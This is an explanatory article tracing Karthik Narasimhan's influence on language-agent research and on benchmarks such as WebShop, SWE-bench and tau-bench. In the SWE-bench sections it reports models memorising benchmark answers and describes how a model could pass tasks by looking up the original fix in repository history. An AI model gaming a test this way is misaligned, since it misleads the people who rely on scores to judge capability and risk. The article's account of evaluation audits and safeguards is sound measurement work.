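# Karthik Narasimhan's influence on AI agent research through his students and benchmarks

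## From text games to "language agents", 2015–2023

Karthik Narasimhan is a computer scientist at Princeton University who studies how software can use language to make decisions. He co-wrote several papers that helped turn language models, the technology behind chatbots, into systems that search the web, write code and deal with customers. He finished his doctorate at MIT in 2017, spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting research scientist and joined Princeton in 2018, according to Princeton University's *Karthik Narasimhan* page. At OpenAI he was the second of four authors on the 2018 paper that introduced GPT, the first of the models that led to ChatGPT. Shunyu Yao, who became his doctoral student, retold a story about that year in Latent Space's podcast interview *Language Agents*. In it, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the paper, urged Narasimhan to stay because they had "just solved" language,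 but Narasimhan was not fully convinced.

He has also been head of research at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, but sources conflict on whether he still is. Narasimhan's homepage, which is undated and has no entries newer than 2024, lists him as on sabbatical from Princeton and working at Sierra. Sierra's page *Karthik Narasimhan*, also undated, gives his title as head of research. *Karthik Narasimhan*, a biography on the website of the data company Snorkel AI, dates his time at Sierra from 2023 to 2025, so it was written in 2025 or later. He probably left in 2025 and the other two pages are out of date, but this can't be confirmed because those pages are undated.

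### Learning to play by reward

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a continuation. An agent, in the older and wider sense of the word, is any program that receives an observation, picks an action and then receives the next observation. The environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game, a website or a real kitchen. Some environments also return a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent by trial and error so that it collects more reward. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

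Narasimhan's early work joined these ideas in text adventure games, where the player gets a written description of a room and types a command. Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015), in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a player that learned from the game's rewards alone. (Narasimhan and Tejas Kulkarni contributed equally; Regina Barzilay was Narasimhan's doctoral adviser.) One neural network turned the description into a list of numbers. Another scored every verb and every object, and the score of a command such as "eat apple" was the average of the two. Each score, written Q, estimated the total reward that would follow. After a move from one state to the next, training pushed the estimate towards

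$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the best estimate available from the new state, shrunk by a discount factor γ.

The researchers wrote some quests to mislead a player that only spotted keywords. Given "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now," the player must go to the kitchen and eat the apple, and it earns nothing for napping in the bedroom. In a larger fantasy game, their player completed 96% of quests, compared with 5% for random commands. But a version that ignored word order completed 82%, so much of that game required little understanding of sentences.

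Machines that learn by trial and error are slow to discover basic facts, such as that apples are food. In an interview, *Opening the Door to Our World* (Hulette, 2019), Narasimhan asked why machines could not get such knowledge from manuals and wikis, as people do. Yao arrived at Princeton that year with a concrete proposal. In his dissertation, *Language Agents*, Yao (2024) recalls telling Narasimhan that GPT-2, then a new model, "should just solve text games", and Narasimhan answering "Sure."

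The game *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which make more than 200 billion possible four-word commands, nearly all of them nonsense. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) trained GPT-2 on transcripts of people playing 590 text games. The resulting model, CALM, proposed 30 commands at each turn, and a reinforcement learner chose among them. In a room with a nailed-up door and a large rug, the proposals included "move rug", which uncovers a trap door. Across 28 games that were not in CALM's training data, the average normalised score was 9.4%, compared with 5.6% for the best earlier player that worked without a list of valid commands. This was a 69% improvement, but it left the games far from solved.

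In a follow-up experiment, Yao, Narasimhan and Matthew Hausknecht of Microsoft replaced every observation and command with a meaningless string of characters. The reinforcement learner did no worse, averaging 25% over 12 games compared with 21% before. Yao took this to mean that the learner had been memorising the games and not using the language at all.

### A shop with an automatic judge

Small closed games can reward memorising, and one remedy is a bigger, messier environment. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), with Narasimhan as senior author, introduced a simulated online shop built from 1.18 million Amazon products, along with 12,087 shopping instructions collected from crowdworkers. The agent can type a search or click a button, and the episode ends when it buys something.

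Scoring the purchase takes no human judge. The crowdworkers wrote each instruction with a target product in front of them, so a program can check what the agent bought against a hidden list of requirements:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes asked for} + \text{options asked for} + 1}$$

One instruction is to buy a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in the rain, has puffy soles and costs less than 90 dollars. Four points are available: two for the attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one for the option (colour) and one for the price. A waterproof pair in the right colour and under the price limit, but with hard soles, earns three quarters of the points. A multiplier lowers the reward for the wrong type of product, so that plant-based meat does not count as butter just because both are "cruelty-free".

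The best agent, which had learned from human demonstrations, met every requirement 29% of the time, compared with 59% for the best human shoppers. On the live Amazon site the trained agents did about as well as in the simulation (25% to 27%), and on eBay somewhat worse (21%). In *Research Statement*, Yao describes the idea behind the benchmark as finding tasks where the outcome is easy to check even though the steps to reach it are long and varied. SWE-bench, the 2023 test of coding agents, applies the same idea to software.

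### ReAct: thinking as a kind of action

Yao had meanwhile been wondering why people beat machines at text games, and decided it was because people think between moves. He told Latent Space that he tried a thinking agent on text games around November 2021, with poor results, but that the idea worked on easier, more practical tasks during an internship at Google. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presented the idea. Five of its seven authors were at Google, and the other two, Yao and Narasimhan, were at Princeton.

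In Yao's kitchen example, the model receives the observation that a dish is cooking and the salt has run out. It first writes a thought that soy sauce can replace the salt, because the dish should be savoury, and that the soy sauce is in the cabinet to the right. The thought doesn't change anything in the kitchen, but it becomes part of the text from which the model continues, and the model then writes an action, "turn right". Without the thought, it would have had to go directly from the missing salt to that action. The environment returns a new observation, a cabinet and a table, and the model's next action is to open the cabinet.

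An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions A. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is everything one can write in language. An action from A goes to the environment and returns an observation, while a thought from L returns no observation and is only added to the context for the next choice. For its main results, ReAct used PaLM, a large Google model of the time, without retraining it. The prompt gave PaLM a few worked examples with handwritten thoughts, and the model continued in the same style.

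With the best of six prompts for each method, ReAct solved 71% of 134 unseen games in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, while the same model acting without thoughts solved 45%. ReAct averaged 57% across its six prompts, a fairer picture of what a user could have expected in 2022, and even its worst prompt (48%) beat the best acting-only one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning without actions. The team checked a sample of the failures by hand and attributed 56% of those from pure reasoning, and none of ReAct's, to invented facts or reasoning. ReAct failed when a search turned up nothing useful, and it sometimes repeated the same thought and action in a loop.

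Researchers dispute why the thoughts helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to close similarity between the worked examples and the test task, and reports that changes as trivial as substituting synonyms could disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to any claim that ReAct gives a model a general ability to plan, but a weaker one to the ALFWorld comparison, because the acting-only prompts used the same examples with the thoughts removed and so had the same similarity to the test task.

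Harrison Chase, whose LangChain software spread ReAct among developers, said in the same podcast that its exact prompt format "probably isn't used super heavily anymore", since developers now train models to call tools directly. But Lambert said in a 2026 lecture, *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, that every modern agent still interleaves reasoning and acting.

Narasimhan co-authored two extensions that followed within months. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which Yao led, has the model write several candidate next thoughts, rate how promising each one is and back out of dead ends, whereas ReAct follows a single line of thought. Yao describes *Reflexion* (2023) as mostly the work of Noah Shinn, then an undergraduate. It has the model write a short note on why an attempt failed, then gives it that note on the next try. Researchers still build on Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience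 of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, pairs it with a ReAct agent to run household devices.

### CoALA's scheme

By 2023 there were many such systems, and each team used its own terms. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) proposed a common scheme, usually called CoALA. Theodore Sumers and Yao were joint first authors, with Narasimhan and the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths. The scheme borrows from programs such as Soar, an older line of AI in which handwritten if-then rules act on a store of current facts, but replaces the rules with a language model.

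CoALA describes an agent by its memory, its possible actions and how it chooses among them. Working memory holds whatever matters to the current decision. Long-term memory can be episodic (what happened before), semantic (facts about the world) or procedural (how to do things, which covers both the model's weights and the agent's code). External actions affect a robot, a person or a website. Internal actions operate only on the agent's own memory. Retrieval copies something from long-term into working memory, reasoning uses the model to write new information into working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. To make decisions, the agent repeatedly proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

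ReAct is a very simple agent on this scheme. Its working memory is the running record of thoughts, actions and observations. It has no long-term memory apart from the model and the code it starts with, so it learns nothing from one task to the next. Its external actions are digital, such as a Wikipedia search, and its only internal action is reasoning. It proposes one action and takes it, with no step for weighing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts adds that step, and Reflexion adds learning.

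CoALA is a classification and makes no testable predictions, so its success depends on whether people find it useful, and some do. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls it the standard reference for agent memory, but criticizes it for putting lasting facts and passing experiences in the same category, with no rule for when either should be replaced or forgotten.

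### Who had "language agents" first?

Yao's dissertation presents language agents as "a new category of agents", though Kenton, Everitt and colleagues had used the name three years earlier in the DeepMind paper *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). They applied it to machine-learning systems that can act only by producing text, in contrast to "delegate agents", which act in the physical world on a person's behalf. They argued that a system limited to words could still deceive or manipulate. One of their examples was Narasimhan's text-game player from 2015.

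The meaning of "language agent" then shifted. The WebShop paper has "grounded language agents" in its title but does not define the term. CoALA applies it to systems that use large language models to interact with the world, and counts SayCan, a 2022 Google project, among the earliest. In SayCan, a language model suggested steps for a robot and a second model ranked them by what the robot could do in its surroundings. Yao's dissertation narrows the term to agents that reason in natural language between observation and action, though neither the observation nor the action has to be text.

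| Work | What makes a language agent | The 2015 game player | SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2021 | It acts only through text | Counts | Does not count |
| Yao and colleagues, WebShop, 2022 | No definition | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sumers and colleagues, CoALA, 2023 | A large language model interacts with the world | Does not count | Counts |
| Yao, dissertation, 2024 | It reasons in language before it acts | Does not count | Does not count, read strictly |

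Narasimhan's homepage follows none of the later definitions: it lists the 2015 player and CALM under "language agents" along with ReAct.

The systems also had forerunners. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) trained a language model to search and browse the web to answer questions. MRKL, a 2022 design from AI21 Labs, let a language model pass parts of a request to tools such as a calculator. Inner Monologue, another Google robot project, fed the results of actions back to the model as text, and the ReAct paper credits it as the first closed loop of this kind and as work that ReAct builds on. The dissertation's claim that CALM was the first work to build an agent from a language model is also too strong. Yao and colleagues had cited earlier game-playing programs that used simple word-sequence models to generate commands, and a 2019 project that trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to produce actions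 in a fantasy setting.

ReAct was a new and influential method, but calling it a "new category" overstates it. It mixed free-form reasoning with action in one simple recipe that worked from a handful of examples on tasks as different as fact-checking and shopping. WebGPT, by contrast, learned from expensive human feedback and had no explicit reasoning step, and SayCan's model went straight to candidate actions. The "monologue" in Inner Monologue consisted mostly of reports on the state of the scene. When the ReAct team imitated that style on ALFWorld, the best prompt in that style reached 53%, compared with 71% for ReAct.

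The phrase "language agents" has not become the standard term. It survives in titles such as *Agent-Reflex: Teaching Language Agents to Act Reflectively* (2026). But *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), which summarises CoALA, uses "LLM agents" for the field in general, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the current adjective. In the survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write of an "Agent Era" and of "tool-calling" agents. Developers use similar terms. In technical reports that Lambert cites, the Chinese lab behind GLM-5 advertises "agentic engineering" and Nvidia advertises "agentic reasoning". Lambert himself talks about tool use and harnesses in his lecture. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that most people now just say "agent" and take the language model for granted.

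## SWE-bench as a standard test of coding agents, 2023–2026

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real problems in real software. Like WebShop, it needs no human judge, because it reuses the tests that programmers often add to check their own bug fixes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, both then at Princeton, were joint first authors. Yao was also an author, and Narasimhan was listed last, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher.

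### How a task works

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report bugs or request features by opening an "issue". Someone may then propose a change to the code, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers can accept. The SWE-bench team collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of each change, and discarded any pull request that didn't turn at least one failing test into a passing one.

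The AI system receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole project as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, meaning a list of lines to add and remove. It has no access to the tests or to the "gold patch", the original human fix. A program applies the system's patch and runs two sets of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check that the patch solves the problem.
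- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They check that the patch has not broken something else.

The patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets. The benchmark's score, the resolve rate, is the share of tasks with a successful patch.

Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so a correct solution can fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of pylint-4551. In this task, a user complains that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, ignores type hints, which are notes in the code on what kind of value to expect. The user wants the diagram to show "a : String". The human fix added a function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model could produce the diagram the user asked for and still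 fail, because the tests stop with an import error before they check any diagram.

At first, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks, or 45 of them. It couldn't browse the project. A keyword search chose which files it saw, and it had to write its patch in a single attempt. In almost half of the tasks, the search at one setting missed every file that needed changing. But even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved only 4.8% of the tasks. When they also removed most of the code that the human fix hadn't changed, it solved 5.9%.

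### An interface for models

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) then introduced an agent that lets the model explore the code, run it and try again, with a thought before each action as in ReAct. Yang and Jimenez were again joint first authors, Narasimhan was second to last, and Ofir Press, another Princeton researcher, was last.

The SWE-agent paper argued that a model needs different tools from a person. Programmers can ignore text they don't need, but everything a model reads uses computation and may distract it. Models also struggled in a plain shell, a text window for typing commands to a computer, partly because a shell gives no feedback when an edit goes wrong. The team therefore designed an "agent-computer interface", a set of commands for the model and a format for their results.

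SWE-agent returns at most 50 matches for a search and suggests narrowing the search if there are more. It shows files 100 lines at a time. A single command replaces a range of lines and shows the result, and a syntax checker rejects edits that would introduce serious errors. SWE-agent also shortens all but the last five results to one line each, to limit how much old information the model has to read.

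With SWE-agent's interface, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system. To measure the interface's effect, the team also tested the model with a plain shell on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks. When the prompt included a worked demonstration, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of these tasks with SWE-agent and 11.0% with the shell. Without a demonstration, it solved 16.3% and 7.3%. The paper reports a gain of 10.7 percentage points, but that figure compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to the shell without one.

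The editing command seems to have been responsible for most of the gain. Without it, SWE-agent scored 10.3%, no better than the shell. Removing only the syntax checker lowered the score by 3 points, a difference of only nine of the 300 tasks. SWE-agent did worse with a search feature borrowed from human software, which made the model step through results one by one. It scored 12.0% with this feature and 15.7% with no search command at all, because the model tended to look at every match and use up its budget.

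Stronger models may not need a special interface. In July 2025, members of the same team released mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python that let a model work in an ordinary shell. According to SWE-bench's website, it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a later and cleaner set of tasks. That was a different test with a much newer model, so the result doesn't show how much a special interface would have added.

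Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, provides a better comparison. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.5 scored between 81% and 83% with mini-SWE-agent and 83.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. In 2024 the choice of scaffold, the software around the model, had mattered far more. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, although the lowest figure came from a setup in which the model couldn't act at all. SWE-agent's special commands probably helped mainly by preventing mistakes that weaker models made, and much of their benefit disappeared as models improved.

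The scaffold can still affect scores in other ways. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. Anthropic switched to mini-SWE-agent for Terminal-Bench because its previous scaffold timed out 2.7 times as often at one setting.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also describes agent-computer interfaces as transitional, but its reason is that programmers should redesign software itself for machines to use. The success of mini-SWE-agent makes that redesign look less urgent, because strong models can work in a shell designed for people.

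### How it became the standard

SWE-bench got little attention when it came out in October 2023. According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, that changed when the start-up Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024. Someone at Cognition had emailed Yang two weeks earlier to say "we have a good number". After the launch, other companies began to compete for higher scores.

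OpenAI found that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified. It paid 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and discarded a task if any of them found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. In one type of discarded task, the model had to reproduce a warning message word for word, although the programmers had chosen the wording in a discussion that the model couldn't read. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's score went from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Some of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the checkers had removed impossible ones.

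Jimenez and Yang co-wrote OpenAI's announcement. Narasimhan did not, but OpenAI thanked him for his part in the original benchmark. So the version that became the standard was largely OpenAI's work, built on a benchmark from his group.

Companies also used SWE-bench in decisions about safety. OpenAI made it one of several tests in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, to help judge whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously. Impossible tasks make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is, which gave OpenAI a reason to remove them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a hard subset of Verified among the autonomy tests for its safety policy.

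By then Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming too easy for this purpose. Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the thresholds below which Anthropic could rule out a higher level of risk from scores alone. The company therefore also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily whether it could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer working remotely, and none thought so.

The scores below come from the two companies' reports. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of tasks made by the data company Scale AI.

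| Model | Date of report | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 33.2% | Did not exist yet |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Not reported | 81.2% |

Verified mostly tests skill at small repairs. The developers who checked its 500 tasks estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

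OpenAI stopped reporting Verified in February 2026. Anthropic continued until at least June, when its comparison table also gave a Verified score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.6%) but none for GPT-5.5. By September, Anthropic had dropped Verified too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports scores on Pro and on two versions from the original SWE-bench team. Fable 5.1 scored 89.1% on Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and 54.7% on Multimodal, where the issues include images such as screenshots. The lower score on Multimodal leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

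### How did models score 95% if so many tasks were flawed?

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after an audit. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required some unstated detail of the human fix, as in pylint-4551. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task didn't ask for. For example, one pull request had fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

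Of 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) were judged flawed in the audit. A model that failed all 82 and solved the other 418 of the benchmark's 500 tasks would score 83.6%. Fable 5 scored 95.0%, or 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have memorized the answers or guessed what the tests required, or the audit may have been too strict.

Models had memorised some of the answers. The tasks and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from different developers, and all three produced details they could only have learned in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, recited details of the problem and the fix. OpenAI selected these examples, and they don't show how many tasks each model had memorised or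 how much this raised its score.

Anthropic tries to keep benchmark material out of its training data. For Opus 4.5, it removed documents that closely matched a benchmark, including any that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark, but it admits that some material got through.

After testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for signs of memorisation. A Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that Mythos Preview had copied it from memory. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks and scored the models again. At a cutoff that removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead had been 13.1 points on Verified. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

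This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that 93.9% was a fair score. The check looks for copied code and comments, but a model may need to remember much less to pass a task. Just remembering the name `get_annotation` would help it pass pylint-4551. OpenAI found a similar case in which GPT-5.2 recalled that a certain parameter had appeared in a later version of Django, a toolkit for building websites, and the hidden tests required that parameter. This is hard to call cheating, since a programmer who knew Django well might have remembered it too. Anthropic's own data also suggest that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks.

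Models can cheat more simply by looking up the human fix if the project's later history is still on the computer. Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks internet access when it runs the test.

Guessing is also plausible, because programmers follow naming conventions. The tests for pylint-4551 also import a function called `get_visibility`, and a model that found that name in the project could well choose `get_annotation` for a similar function. Guessing is much less likely to work when the tests cover bugs that the task doesn't mention.

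The audit may also have been too strict, or at least some of the tasks it called flawed may have been solvable. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved many of them some of the time, even though OpenAI described the flawed ones as "extremely difficult or impossible" even for the best model or human. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in Verified contained errors. The 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed are 16% of the total, and it didn't audit 362 of the tasks. If Epoch's lower figure is right, a model could score 95% without passing any flawed tasks.

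The scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI found fewer memorised answers there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix, yet scores on Pro have also passed the limit that an audit implies. Many of the flawed tasks in both benchmarks were probably unfair but still solvable, and memorisation probably helped with some of the others. A difference of a few points near the top of Verified is weak evidence of which model is the better programmer.

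Jimenez and colleagues had anticipated that models might memorise the tasks, and their method can produce new ones from issues that appeared after a model was trained. But developers kept reporting scores on the same 500 tasks, partly because a fixed set makes it easy to compare a new model with earlier ones.

### SWE-bench Pro and later tests

When OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI had made Pro without the original team and used the SWE-bench name without Yang's blessing, though he told Latent Space that "it's a great benchmark". Pro's tasks need larger code changes than Verified's, often across several files. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

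OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is undated but cites a score that Anthropic published in June 2026.

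Other broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4%. A model that failed only the remaining broken tasks would score about 75% to 77%. The best models score above 80%, so they must be passing some tasks that the auditors considered unfairly hard.

Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Pro in September 2026, along with several newer benchmarks. Narasimhan co-led another new one, Senior SWE-Bench, that year. Writing new tasks prevents models from having seen the answers, but the tests can still reject good solutions. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks were written from scratch. Anthropic examined the failures and found that some of the model's solutions were as good as the reference solution or more thorough, but failed because the hidden tests fitted only the reference.

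## Tau-bench and the measurement of reliability, 2024–2026

SWE-bench gives a model the whole problem at the start and counts one good answer as a success. A customer service agent has to deal with customers who leave out details or ask for things the rules forbid, and it has to handle the same request correctly thousands of times. Yao, Shinn and colleagues built *τ-bench* (2024) at Sierra, where Narasimhan was working and Yao was an intern, to test these abilities. Narasimhan was again the last author. Tau stands for "Tool-Agent-User".

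### From a conversation to a score

In tau-bench, the agent works for a fictional shop or airline, with a written company policy and tools that read or change the company's database. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer. It follows instructions the agent can't see and doesn't see which tools the agent uses. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In one retail task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The agent therefore has to find the order, notice the conflict, look up the cheapest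 bed and chair, and work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. It should tell her both amounts and, once she agrees, return the bottle.

A program then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would produce. The agent passes if the two are identical and its messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64", however they are phrased. The program doesn't check every rule, so an agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the policy and still pass.

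This kind of scoring works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. The team therefore ran GPT-4 Turbo on each draft task, read the conversations and reworded the customer's instructions until they seemed unambiguous.

### Getting it right every time

Coding researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where someone can run the tests and keep the version that works. A customer-service agent gets one chance with each customer, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, then

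$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose k successful attempts, and the denominator counts the ways to choose any k attempts.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, its pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, 15 contain only successes, so its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures, any four attempts must include a success.

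Pass^k can also distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while one that solves every task in six attempts out of eight has a pass^4 of 21%. A company could send the requests that the first agent always fails to its staff, but it couldn't predict when the second would fail.

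GPT-4o, the best of 12 models in 2024, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on average. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. A 61% chance of success on every task would have given a pass^8 of only about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

When the team removed the written policy, GPT-4o's score on the retail tasks fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests it relied largely on common sense there. Its score on the airline tasks fell by 22.4 points, because common sense isn't enough to work out an airline's baggage and refund rules.

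On tau-bench, prompts in the style of ReAct, one of Narasimhan's earlier methods, did better than prompts without written reasoning but worse than the models' built-in function calling. The team didn't use Reflexion, another of his methods, because an agent serving a real customer can't fail, reflect and start again.

### Tau²-bench: customers who can act

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), again with Narasimhan as last author, added telecom tasks in which the simulated customer has a phone with 30 functions, such as switching off aeroplane mode. The agent must talk the customer through the repair, as technical support often requires.

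A program assembles these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, functions that repair it and a check that the phone works again. The program confirms that the full set of repairs solves the task and that no partial set does. It produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

GPT-4.1 solved 74% of retail tasks but only 34% of telecom tasks. Its telecom score rose by 18 points when the researchers let it operate the phone directly instead of guiding another person, which means that guiding someone accounted for much of the difficulty.

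Barres and colleagues also checked how often the simulated customer made mistakes, such as contradicting its instructions. It made mistakes in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones, and 16% of telecom ones. The mistakes made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones, and 6% of telecom ones. The rates were lower for telecom, probably because a phone with fixed functions limits what the simulator can make up.

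Even a modest error rate in the simulated customer can sharply lower pass^k. If simulator errors spoiled 12% of retail conversations at random, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^8 of about 36%. The real effect is probably smaller, because some tasks are likely to confuse the simulator more than others. In the 2024 study, Yao and colleagues also attributed 36 of the 40 GPT-4o failures they examined to the agent. Still, pass^k measures the reliability of the agent and the simulated customer together.

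### Tau³-bench: documents and voice

The next release, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* of March 2026, added document search and speech. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. A typical task requires about 19 of them. The documents also mention 51 tools that the agent can't use until it finds them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the agent has to cancel it because of the card's rules and recent transactions.

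The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the banking tasks, and no system had a pass^4 above 13.4%. When the researchers gave the agents the right documents, the best score was only 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the problem. With one search method, GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) replaced the typed conversation with a phone call in which both sides can talk and listen at once. The simulated caller may have an accent, call from a noisy café or interrupt. The simulation doesn't have to run in real time, so a slow but capable model can play the caller.

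Sierra reports that voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks on a clear line and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Text models scored about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. Many calls failed at the identity check, where an agent that misheard one letter of a name or code couldn't go any further. In May 2026 Victor Barres, a Sierra researcher, wrote that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't reason. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* page still lists the test as unsaturated.

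### Hyper-tau-bench: building the agent

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026), pronounced "hyper-tau-bench", tests whether AI systems can build a customer-service agent, a harder job than acting as one. A coding agent receives a company's records, including handbooks, emails, spreadsheets and recorded calls. In some tasks it can question a simulated client who knows rules that the records omit. It may also inherit flawed code or face a faulty connection to the company's database. It has eight hours to deliver an agent that runs within a fixed budget. Simulated customers then test that agent on requests that the coding agent has never seen.

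The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of these tests. An expert's agents passed 82.2%, but the expert was one of the benchmark's authors and already knew the correct rules. The expert's result shows what is possible, but a typical engineer might do much worse.

The overall score depends heavily on banking, which accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks. Opus 5's agents scored 72.8% in retail, 55.9% in airline, 48.2% in telecom and only 5.9% in banking. If the four areas counted equally, its score would be 45.7%. The expert's agents scored 79.8% in banking, which suggests most of those tasks are solvable.

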